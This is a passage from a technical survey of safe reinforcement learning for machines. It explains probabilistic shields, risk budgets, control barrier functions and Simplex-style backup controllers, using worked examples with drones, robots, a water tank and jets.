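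Their other tests show that a shield may need to model very little of the world. In the video game Seaquest, a neural network steered a submarine using only the images on the screen. The shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen supply and the number of divers it had picked up. It made the submarine surface before the oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers. The submarine never broke either rule, and its scores were about the same as without the shield. In the water tank, all the learners found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. The program took at most two seconds to compute the shields for the tank, the grids and a simulated car.

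### Bounding the probability of a violation

A safety game treats a one-in-a-billion event the same way as a likely one. Könighofer and colleagues show the drawback in a simulation of a drone that delivers packages among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take the longest route, around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. With these shields, the drone learned faster and received more reward than it did with no shield or with the strict one.

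*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that tolerate some risk. A program computes the probability that each action will lead to a violation, assuming the learner acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks an action if this probability is too high, either in absolute terms or compared with the safest alternative. TempestPy uses an absolute threshold, and if every action exceeds it, the library allows only the least risky ones.

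A shield that assumes safe behavior after each action can allow more total risk than the operator accepts. Suppose a drone has to pass four blocks of buildings, and its operator accepts a 5% chance of a crash over the whole trip. At each block, it can fly through a gap, with a 4% chance of crashing, or take a detour with no risk. A shield that judges each action separately allows the first gap, since 4% is less than 5% and the drone could take detours from then on. It allows the second gap for the same reason. A drone that takes all four gaps crashes with probability $1 - 0.96^4$, or about 15%.

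*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of this kind in tests. In one power-management task with a 1% limit on the probability of a violation, a shield that judged each action separately allowed every action the learner chose, and the actual probability was 48%.

They also proved that no shield can fully solve the problem using only the run so far. Suppose a gust carries the drone east or west with equal probability, and each side has a gap with a 10% chance of a crash and a detour with none. The limit is again 5%. A policy that takes the gap in the east and the detour in the west is safe, since its total risk is $0.5 \times 10\% = 5\%$. The reverse policy is safe too, but one that takes the gap on both sides has a risk of 10%. Once the drone is in the east, the run so far doesn't show what the policy would have done in the west.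 Blocking the gap on either side would interfere with a safe policy, but allowing it on both sides would let the unsafe policy through. Heck and colleagues show that such a case exists for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1. A shield can always be both safe and minimally interfering only when the limit is zero, as in the water tank.

A shield can still be safe if it allows fewer actions, for example by allowing the eastern gap and always blocking the western one. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of what the learner tried to do. They add one permission at a time and keep it only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. They tested this on a drone-delivery task where the limit on the chance of a violation was 20% and the unshielded learner's chance was 24%. A zero-risk shield allowed 21% of the learner's choices, while the new shield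 allowed 66% with a 20% chance of a violation.

### A risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the impossibility result by having the learner declare its plans. They add a risk budget $q$ to each state, which begins at the overall limit $p$. Along with each action $a$, the learner assigns a budget $q(s')$ to every state $s'$ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice only if

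$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, q(s') \;\le\; q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s') \;\text{ for every } s',$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ and $\beta(s')$ is the lowest violation probability that any policy could achieve from there. In practice, $\beta$ is a close upper bound that a program computes in advance. An unsafe state has $\beta = 1$.

For the drone with four blocks, the budget starts at 5%. If it flies through the first gap, it crashes with probability 0.04, and a crash needs a budget of 1. The budget after a successful passage therefore has to satisfy $0.04 \times 1 + 0.96\,q' \le 0.05$, so $q'$ is at most 1.04%. This is too little to always fly through another 4% gap, but the learner may randomize. It can fly through the second gap with probability 0.26 and take detours after that, which brings its total risk to exactly 5%. In the gust example, the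 learner can assign 10% to the east and nothing to the west, or the reverse, which gives the shield the information it lacked.

Because the first condition prevents the expected budget from increasing and every unsafe state has a budget of 1, the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the initial budget $p$. The shield also rules out almost no safe behavior, because a safe policy can assign each next state a budget equal to the risk the policy will actually take from there. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under the shield is the best of all safe policies if $\beta$ is exact, and nearly the best if $\beta$ is a close bound and the limit leaves some slack.

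The experiments covered a media-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pacman, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training. Two standard methods that rely on training alone to respect a risk limit also seemed to learn the limit, but neither achieved a good reward in every task.

Because the learner has to choose budgets as well as actions, engineers can't simply put this shield behind an existing policy. Learning was also slower in some tasks, most clearly in one where the direct route to the goal led through lava and the learner had to find a bridge. The method also assumes that engineers know the true probability of every transition that matters for safety.

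### Probabilities learned from samples

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop that last assumption. Their program samples each action many times in each state and computes an interval that should contain each transition probability. The shield then applies the budget rule to the worst probabilities within the intervals:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\, q(s') \;\le\; q ,$$

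where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of all distributions that fit the intervals.

If the drone crashes in 4 of 100 sample flights through a gap, the 95% interval for the crash probability runs from about 1% to 10%. The shield has to use the upper end of the interval, so with a budget of 5%, it lets the drone take the gap only about half the time. After 400 crashes in 10,000 flights, the interval narrows to between 3.6% and 4.4%. The drone may now take the first gap, leaving a budget of 0.6%, compared with 1.04% when the probability was known. In a full model, all the intervals have to be correct at the same time. With a thousand unknown transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only 0.005%, so it has to be considerably wider.

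The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the chance of a violation is at most $p$. In the remaining 5% of cases, at least one interval is wrong and the proof gives no bound. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best reward under the shield approaches the best safe reward as the intervals shrink.

Treating the measured frequencies as exact is simpler but less safe. A gap with a true crash probability of 4% will produce two or fewer crashes in about 23% of samples of 100 flights. A shield built on an estimate of 2% would let the drone fly through at least two such gaps, and flying through two carries a real crash risk of 7.8%. In experiments with media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, shields built on measured frequencies earned high rewards but often broke the limit when samples were small or moderate. The robust shields met the limit but earned less until they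 had more data. In a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the required limit.

These experiments used only 15 test episodes per evaluation, too few to confirm a small risk, so the case for safety depends mainly on the theorem. The program also needs samples of dangerous actions, and crashing a real drone 400 times to measure a gap would be impractical. The experiments used a simulator, so the guarantee applies to a real drone only if the simulator's probabilities are right. Samples alone also can't prove that an event is impossible, so engineers have to know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for those that do.

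### The number of states

All these shields require a program to analyze the whole model, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that the model tracks. If a truck and three cars each have 100 possible positions and 20 possible speeds, the four vehicles have $2{,}000^4$ combinations, or 16 trillion. Könighofer and colleagues say that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. Many tests use much smaller models. The largest model that Heck and colleagues used had 87,000 states, and the Pacman model in *Probabilistic Shielding* had just over 100,000. TempestPy stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

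The main remedy is to leave out whatever has no effect on safety. The Pacman shield leaves out the coins, since only the ghost is dangerous. Tracking 100 coins, each either present or eaten, would multiply the number of states by $2^{100}$. This helps less for the truck, because the other cars are the danger and have to be tracked.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield while the system runs, so they don't have to analyze the whole model. For example, a service robot moving down a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end. In the meantime, a program works out which states the robot and everyone around it might be in by then, and how risky each of the robot's options would be over a limited number of further steps. Because the program examines only situations the robot could soon meet, the method can handle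 large or changing environments.

In exchange, the method gives up two parts of the original guarantee. There is no upper limit on how long the computation takes, so the robot must be able to wait for a late answer, which a truck on a freeway cannot do. Because the shield looks only a limited time ahead, it can also miss a danger until it is too late to avoid. In the water tank, a shield that looked only two seconds ahead would let the valve open at 94 liters, because the level could reach at most 98 in that time. A second later, the overflow would be within its horizon, but the three-second rule would already prevent the valve from closing.

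## Barrier functions and backup controllers for moving machines

A moving robot's position, speed and motor commands are real numbers, so a shield's table of safe actions would be infinite. Engineers can round the values to a grid, but the shield then has to treat every state in a cell like the worst one, and the grid soon becomes too large to store. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses eight variables to describe a fighter jet and 13 to describe a small quadrotor drone. At 100 values per variable, grids for these would need $10^{16}$ and $10^{26}$ cells.

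Engineers have two main options. They can describe the safe states with a formula that a filter uses to compute the allowed commands, or they can have the filter simulate an emergency maneuver and check that it would still work.

### Safe now and safe later

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 meter from a wall. If $x$ is its distance from the wall in meters, the acceptable states are those where $h = x - 1$ is zero or more. A robot 1.2 meters from the wall and moving toward it at 2 meters per second is in an acceptable state. But if its brakes can slow it by at most 2 meters per second every second, it needs 1 meter to stop, so it can no longer avoid breaking the rule and will end up 0.2 meters from the wall.

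A filter therefore has to keep the robot in a smaller, control-invariant set. Singletary and colleagues define a set as control-invariant if some controller that respects the actuator limits keeps every path that starts in the set inside it forever. The water tank's winning region was a set of this kind. The learned policy can operate only inside the control-invariant set, so engineers want that set to be as large as possible.

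### The barrier condition

A control barrier function turns such a set into a limit on commands. Engineers first describe the machine's motion as

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u ,$$

where $x$ is now the whole state, $u$ is the command, $f$ gives the motion that happens without any command, and $g$ gives the command's effect. In the definition that So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, use, $h$ is a control barrier function if it is negative in every failure state and if, wherever $h(x) \ge 0$, some allowed command satisfies

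$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, usually a constant gain times $h$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. With a constant gain $\alpha$, $h$ can never drop below $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so if a machine starts with $h$ above zero, $h$ stays above zero.

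The filter looks for the allowed command nearest to the learned one. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes this as

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \; \|u - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x) ,$$

with $u$ restricted to what the actuators can do. The condition is linear in $u$, so a computer can solve the problem efficiently at each step.

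For the robot, assume at first that it can change speed instantly, and let $u$ be its speed toward the wall. Then $h = x - 1$ falls at the rate $u$, and with a gain of 0.5 per second the condition becomes

$$u \le 0.5\,(x - 1) .$$

| Distance from the wall | Speed limit | Learned command | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
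| 1.4 m | 0.2 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 0 m/s |

If the learned policy keeps outputting 1.8 meters per second toward the wall, the filter slows the robot as it approaches. Starting from 3 meters, the robot is 1.74 meters from the wall after two seconds and 1.27 meters after four, and it never quite gets as close as 1 meter. A later section covers robots that get stuck in this way. The filter changes the policy's command as little as possible. If the policy's output at 3 meters is 1.8 meters per second toward the wall and 0.7 along it, the nearest allowed command is 1.0 toward the wall and still 0.7 along it.

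The gain determines how early the filter acts. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the filter begins to slow a robot traveling at 1.8 meters per second when the wall is 4.6 meters away. With a gain of 2 per second, it begins when the wall is 1.9 meters away. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same choice of gain for a filter that acts in discrete steps, where the gain is the fraction of the remaining margin that the machine may use up in one step. At a fraction of 1, the filter only requires the next state to be safe, while at a fraction close to 0 it intervenes early and gently.

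### Limited brakes

Real robots can't change speed instantly. With braking limited to 2 meters per second squared, as above, a robot moving at 2 meters per second needs 1 meter to stop, so it must start braking at full force by the time it is 2 meters from the wall.

The function $h = x - 1$ no longer works. The command is now an acceleration $a$, which takes time to change the speed, so at any instant $h$ falls at the current speed $v$ whatever the filter commands. The remedy is to include the braking distance, $v^2/(2 \times 2) = v^2/4$, in the function. For a robot moving toward the wall,

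$$h(x, v) = x - 1 - \frac{v^2}{4}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v}{2}\,a .$$

Full braking, $a = -2$, makes the rate of change of $h$ zero, so at least one allowed command always satisfies the condition. The states with $h \ge 0$ therefore form a control-invariant set. With the gain of 0.5, the condition becomes $a \le h/v - 2$. At 2 meters per second, the filter forbids speeding up at distances of 6 meters or less, requires braking of at least 1 meter per second squared at 4 meters, and requires full braking at 2 meters.

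A filter that ignores the actuator limits can reach a state where it has no permitted command. A robot following the earlier speed limit, $0.5(x-1)$, has to slow down by half its current speed per second. At 6 meters per second, it has to brake at 3 meters per second squared, which is more than its brakes can do. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study such conflicts between safety and actuator limits, which leave the optimization without a solution. For machines with linear equations of motion, they compute the region where a solution exists and identify conflicts that no choice of gain can remove.

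### Why valid functions are hard to find

The braking formula was easy to find because the robot moves along a line and has one obvious way to stay safe. A jet can roll, climb and turn, its engine and control surfaces have limits, and the best escape depends on all eight state variables. According to Singletary and colleagues, engineers have systematic ways to construct control-invariant sets when commands can be arbitrarily large, but constructing them becomes quite difficult when commands have limits.

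Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is an exact method that computes the largest control-invariant set by solving a partial differential equation. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a shield. A filter that uses a barrier function needs little computation at run time, but someone still has to find a valid function, and the same paper says that this scales poorly beyond modest numbers of variables. If engineers settle for a simple function that they can verify, it may mark only a small part of the truly safe region, leaving the learned policy little room to work in.

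### Simplex: switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues starts from a controller instead of a formula. It pairs an untrusted advanced controller, which may be a neural network, with a simpler, verified backup controller. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "recoverable region" for the states from which the backup can meet the safety requirement. The system switches to the backup when the machine is about to leave this region.

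*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) derives the switching rule for a simulated rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover's top speed is 0.8 meters per second and it brakes at 1.6 meters per second squared, so it can stop within $0.8^2/(2 \times 1.6) = 0.2$ meters. The rule adds 0.2 meters of clearance and 0.01 meters for obstacles that might jut into the gaps between sensors. At top speed, the rover is therefore recoverable if its nearest sensor reading is at least 0.41 meters. Every tenth of a second, the rule simulates the network's command for one step and switches to the backup if the resulting state would not be recoverable.

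In the example of the robot approaching a wall, Simplex with ten checks a second lets the robot travel at 2 meters per second until it is about 2.2 meters away, then brakes at full force. The barrier function with a gain of 0.5 starts to slow it at 6 meters. Simplex interferes later but much more abruptly, which is a drawback if the robot is carrying a tray of glasses.

Simplex depends on a proof that the backup controller works. Maderbacher and colleagues criticize much of the earlier work for assuming this proof instead of supplying it. Verification programs usually approximate the set of states the machine could reach by enclosing it in simple geometric shapes, and the errors in these approximations build up. The region where the backup is proven to work is therefore smaller than the region where it actually works, so the backup takes over when it doesn't need to.

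Their remedy is to start with a small proven region and extend it while the machine runs. When the advanced controller proposes a command that leads outside the region, a program tries to prove that the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there. If the proof succeeds, the program adds the new states to the region. If it fails, the program can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region and add that sequence to the backup controller. The backup controls the machine until one of these works.

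The tests used simulated versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks, with a backup that steers the car to the center line and stops it. Computing the first region took about 20 minutes, each new proof took less than a second, and checking whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. A proof can cover a small or a large neighborhood around the new state. Over seven and a half laps, the smallest neighborhoods led to 2,945 extensions and 123 takeovers by the backup, while the largest led to 803 extensions and 268 takeovers, because proofs about large neighborhoods failed more often. The simulated car could change speed instantly, so the tests left out the braking distance that makes early switching necessary on a real track.

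### Checking an escape plan at run time

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a verified backup controller. The system always stores an escape plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the backup controller extends it into a new plan. A checker then simulates the new plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one, and the machine carries out the proposed command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

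Suppose the robot is 2.3 meters from the wall, moving toward it at 2 meters per second, and the learned policy commands it to hold that speed for another tenth of a second. The backup controller proposes a plan to follow that command and then brake. The robot would travel 0.2 meters, then 1 meter while braking, and stop 1.1 meters from the wall, so the checker accepts the plan. A tenth of a second later, the robot is 2.1 meters from the wall and the policy again commands it to hold speed. The new plan would end 0.9 meters from the wall, so the checker rejects it. The robot follows the stored plan instead, braking immediately and stopping 1.1 meters from the wall.

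Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the checker accepts only plans that are safe forever. The proof is by induction. If the stored plan is safe from the current state, the rest of it is safe from the next state, and only another safe plan can replace it. A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second theorem that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup always finds one, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

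A finite plan can keep a machine safe forever if it ends in a state the machine can maintain. A car's plan can end with the car parked at the roadside. Aircraft can't stop, so in the tests their plans had to end with every aircraft flying nearly level and the distance between each pair increasing.

In the first case study, simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers used numerical optimization, which Mehmood and colleagues cut short so that it would sometimes produce bad plans. Ten times in the test with 12 robots, the checker rejected a new plan and used the stored one instead. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. The minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

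The second study used a detailed simulation of F-16 jets flying toward each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and were designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two jets pass within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With the checker and a limit of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made the jets swerve widely, keeping them 5,342 feet apart. The checker let them fly straighter paths, with a smallest distance of 1,600 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone were unsafe again, while the checked system kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

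A margin of half a foot is enough only when the simulation is exact. For real aircraft, the checker would have to test every position that wind and sensor errors allow. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots in about 2 milliseconds per check, but the robots' equations of motion were linear and much simpler than a jet's. Their flight simulator ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that rate, simulating a 60-second plan for 15 aircraft takes about 16 seconds on one processor, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. If the checks finish late, the aircraft stay safe, but they follow old escape plans instead of flying to their destinations.

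### Returning control and retraining

In the original Simplex, once the backup takes over, it stays in control, so a single bad command from the neural network can end the mission. Phan and colleagues return control to the network when the danger has passed, and retrain it while the backup is in control.

The condition for returning control has to be stricter than the condition for taking it away, or the two controllers would keep swapping. The rover's network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away, which is 0.4 meters more than the rover needs at top speed. This rules out another handover for at least the next four steps. For machines without a simple distance to measure, another option is to simulate the network for a while and return control if it would not trigger a handover.

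While the backup drives, the network continues to propose commands that the rover doesn't carry out. A simulation works out where each command would have led, and the training algorithm gives the network a large penalty, 20,000 points in the rover's case, if the resulting state would have been unrecoverable. The network can therefore learn from mistakes that the rover never makes. (The next section compares ways of training on blocked commands.)

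Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points among 12 fixed obstacles. The backup took over in 456 runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates to the network. They tested the network without the backup from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for 3 million more samples helped less, probably because the retraining concentrated on the places where the network had trouble.

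They also simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the device can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the backup controller turns off the pump. The network, which they had deliberately undertrained, at first reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after 61 updates. The guarantee covers only low blood sugar. Turning off the pump doesn't prevent high blood sugar, so the network had to learn to avoid it from the reward.

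Eight failures in 1,000 runs is still far too many for a rover without a backup. Retraining reduces how often the backup has to intervene, but the guarantee comes from the backup and the switching rule.

### Sets defined by a backup controller

A backup controller can also supply the control-invariant set that a barrier function needs. Engineers begin with a small set $\mathcal{B}$ of states that they can certify by hand, such as "stopped, at least 1 meter from the wall", in which the backup can keep the machine forever. They then include every state from which the backup reaches $\mathcal{B}$ in time without breaking the rule on the way. In the notation of Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the larger set is

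$$\mathcal{C}_T = \{\, x : \Phi(x,t) \in \mathcal{S} \;\text{ for all } t \in [0,T], \;\text{ and }\; \Phi(x,T) \in \mathcal{B} \,\} ,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of acceptable states, $T$ is a time limit and $\Phi(x,t)$ is the state that the machine reaches after the backup has driven it from $x$ for a time $t$.

Suppose the robot's backup controller brakes at 2 meters per second squared, with a limit of one second. A robot moving at 2 meters per second, 2.5 meters from the wall, is in the set because it would stop after one second, 1.5 meters from the wall. At the same speed but 1.8 meters from the wall, it is not in the set, because it would stop only 0.8 meters from the wall.

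The set is control-invariant because the backup keeps the machine inside it. Suppose the backup has driven the first robot for 0.4 seconds. The rest of the maneuver takes 0.6 seconds and never breaks the rule, and the robot can then stand still for the remaining 0.4 seconds. The new state therefore also leads to $\mathcal{B}$ within one second, so it belongs to the set. The same reasoning applies to any machine at every later moment, as long as the backup can keep the machine in $\mathcal{B}$ once it gets there.

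The filter can check whether the current state belongs to the set by simulating the backup once from that state, so nobody has to compute the whole set. More state variables make the simulation slower, but the filter still needs only one, whereas a grid would need many times more cells. In practice, the filter checks the simulated path at a finite number of points, so engineers need a margin for what could happen between them. One example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses steps of 0.05 seconds over three seconds.

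The set may leave out states that are safe. A robot 20 meters from the wall at 3 meters per second doesn't belong to the set above, because it needs 1.5 seconds to stop and the limit is one second. A longer time limit fixes this but requires longer simulations. A weak backup also shrinks the set. If it brakes at only 1 meter per second squared, a robot at 2 meters per second has to be 3 meters from the wall instead of 2. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) compared such sets with those from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and another standard method. They found that a good backup gives a set close to the largest possible one in many practical problems. Yun and colleagues observe that simple hand-designed backups often recover only a small part of that largest set, so their method, PS2-RL, described in the next section, learns the backup by reinforcement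 learning.

The filter also needs a measure of how close the machine is to the edge of the set. Singletary and colleagues use the smallest margin along the simulated path:

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\, \min_{t \in [0,T]} h\big(\Phi(x,t)\big), \;\; h_{\mathcal{B}}\big(\Phi(x,T)\big) \Big\} ,$$

where $h$ and $h_{\mathcal{B}}$ are zero or more inside $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{B}$. One way to use $h_I$ is to put it into the barrier condition and look for the nearest allowed command. This optimization always has a solution, because the backup's own command satisfies the condition. But the filter has to work out how a small change in the current state would alter the whole simulated path, which becomes expensive for machines with many variables.

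Singletary and colleagues avoid that calculation by mixing the two commands:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\, h_I)} .$$

With $\beta = 2$, the backup supplies 14% of the command when $h_I$ is 1, 82% when it is 0.1, and all of it at the edge of the set. The machine can't cross the edge because the backup alone is in control there. In September 2024 tests of this filter on a modified F-16, a human pilot took the place of the learned policy. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits, although the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g.

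### Room for disturbances

An escape that works in simulation can fail on a real machine if wind or a slippery floor moves the machine off the predicted path. Berrueta and colleagues object that a set defined by a backup controller shows only whether the escape works, not how quickly the machine recovers or how large a disturbance it can withstand. They also object that filters of this kind reduce performance, because the machine follows a compromise between the learned behavior and the backup whenever the safety condition is active.

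Their alternative is closer to Simplex. The learned controller runs unmodified until a single switch to a trusted recovery controller. Engineers certify a tube around the path that the recovery controller follows, and inside it the distance to the path shrinks at a rate of at least $\gamma$. If a disturbance pushes the machine away at a speed of at most $\bar d$, the distance $L$ after the switch satisfies

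$$L(t) \;\le\; e^{-\gamma t} L(0) + \frac{\bar d}{\gamma}\big(1 - e^{-\gamma t}\big) .$$

The machine can't leave a tube of radius $r$ as long as $\bar d \le \gamma r$. With a radius of 2 meters and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 per second, the recovery controller can keep the machine inside the tube against a push of up to 1 meter per second. Under a steady push of 0.4 meters per second, the machine eventually settles within 0.8 meters of the path. Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on a full-size autonomous race car in the rain, where it repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive line at the limit of its grip. Engineers still have to find and certify the tube, but they need an accurate model of only the recovery controller's behavior, not the learned controller's.

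So and colleagues measure a state's safety by the smallest total disturbance, such as a gust's strength added up over its duration, that would make the machine fail while a fallback controller is driving. By this measure, a robot walking away from a nearby box can be safer than its small clearance suggests, because a gust would have to turn it around first. The filter switches to the fallback when this minimum drops to a chosen threshold, and the machine then stays safe as long as the total disturbance from that point remains below the threshold. This allows for short, violent gusts that a fixed limit on wind strength would exclude, but the total disturbance from a steady breeze will eventually exceed any threshold.

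Because this effort is hard to compute exactly, So and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it. They test the resulting filter in a simulated crowd whose five members move faster than the robot can. It balances avoiding collisions and finishing the course better than filters built for a fixed disturbance limit. The researchers state that the safety proof applies to the exact value and does not automatically extend to the network's estimate.

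## Training the learned part inside the safety limits

A shield that overrides actions changes the data the learner trains on. Suppose the learner proposes "open" when the hot-water tank is at 95 liters, and the shield keeps the valve closed. A second later the learner receives 3 points for low energy use, but those points came from keeping the valve closed. Engineers have to decide what value the training algorithm records for "open", which affects how the policy would behave without the shield.

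### The reward for an overridden action

Alshiekh and colleagues compare two ways to handle a proposal that the shield rejects. In both, the learner records 3 points for "stay closed", the action the shield carried out. In the first, it also records a penalty for the rejected proposal, such as −10 for "open". In the second, it gives the rejected proposal the same reward as its replacement, so "open" also gets 3 points.

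Crediting the proposed action with the reward doesn't teach the learner to prefer the safe proposal, because "open" and "stay closed" lead to the same valve setting, water level and reward. The finished policy may propose "open" at 95 liters half the time. This does no harm while the shield is on, but it could flood the tank if someone turned the shield off.

Penalizing unsafe proposals makes them less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still make them. The learner records a penalty only for proposals it has made. If it never proposed "open" at 97 liters during training, its estimate for that case is a guess. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, whether or not the engineers penalize unsafe proposals.

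Penalties can also make a learner too cautious. Learners usually explore by adding random variation to their actions. If a drone's best route runs along the edge of a no-fly zone, this variation will trigger the filter on many steps. With crediting, these corrections don't reduce the drone's reward, while a penalty gives it a reason to fly farther from the edge. In the 15-by-9 grid test described earlier, none of the penalized learners found the best route, though Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain why.

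*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) criticizes fixed penalties because they ignore how unsafe the proposal was. If the speed limit near a wall is 1 meter per second, proposing 1.1 costs as much as proposing 5. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead subtracts the size of the correction from the reward:

$$\tilde r = r - \| a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \| .$$

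A proposal of 1.8 meters per second now loses 0.8 points, and one of 1.1 loses 0.1. According to *Safety Filtering While Training*, an optimal policy trained with both a filter and such a penalty never needs correcting, because it could propose the corrected action itself and avoid the penalty. Real training stops short of the optimum, so engineers can expect the filter to make fewer corrections but still make some.

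The system in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* also learns a model of how the robot moves, so it needs a record of the executed actions as well as the proposed ones. The policy learns from the proposed actions, and the model learns from the executed ones. If the model were trained on the proposed actions instead, it would learn that a command of 1.8 meters per second moves the robot at 1 meter per second.

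### When filtering costs nothing

Many researchers have assumed that overriding a learner limits how good it can become. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that this need not happen. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest control-invariant set of safe states, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contain the actions that are certain to keep the machine inside it from state $s$. They call a filter $\phi$ perfect if, for every state in $\Omega^*$,

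$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) .$$

A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe.

They then treat the filter as part of the learner's environment. Proposing $a$ has whatever effect $\phi(s,a)$ has, and earns the reward of $\phi(s,a)$, which is the crediting rule. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter do not change over time, that every training run starts inside $\Omega^*$, and that a perfect filter exists. It has three parts:

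- The machine stays inside $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes of this kind also converges with the filter, provided that its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold.
- If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then that policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the real one.

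The proof of the third part depends on one equation. For any estimate $V$ of how valuable each next state $s'$ is,

$$\max_{a} \big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\} \;=\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\} .$$

The left side is the maximum over all proposals for a filtered learner, and the right side is the maximum over the safe actions for an ideal planner. The two maxima are equal because the filter turns the full list of proposals into exactly the list of safe actions. In the tank at 95 liters, the learner can propose "open" or "stay closed", but both result in "stay closed", the planner's only option. Since the maxima are equal in every state, the best achievable reward is the same for both.

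The benchmark in this theorem is the best safe policy. A truck that runs red lights may arrive sooner than any truck that stops, and the operator loses that time by using the filter.

Filtering also lowers the final performance if the filter blocks safe actions. For example, a tank shield that overestimates the inflow may forbid opening the valve at 94 liters even though doing so would be safe. If the cheapest way to run the heater involves opening the valve at that level, the learned policy cannot find it, however long it trains. A backup controller that can recover from only part of $\Omega^*$ has the same effect.

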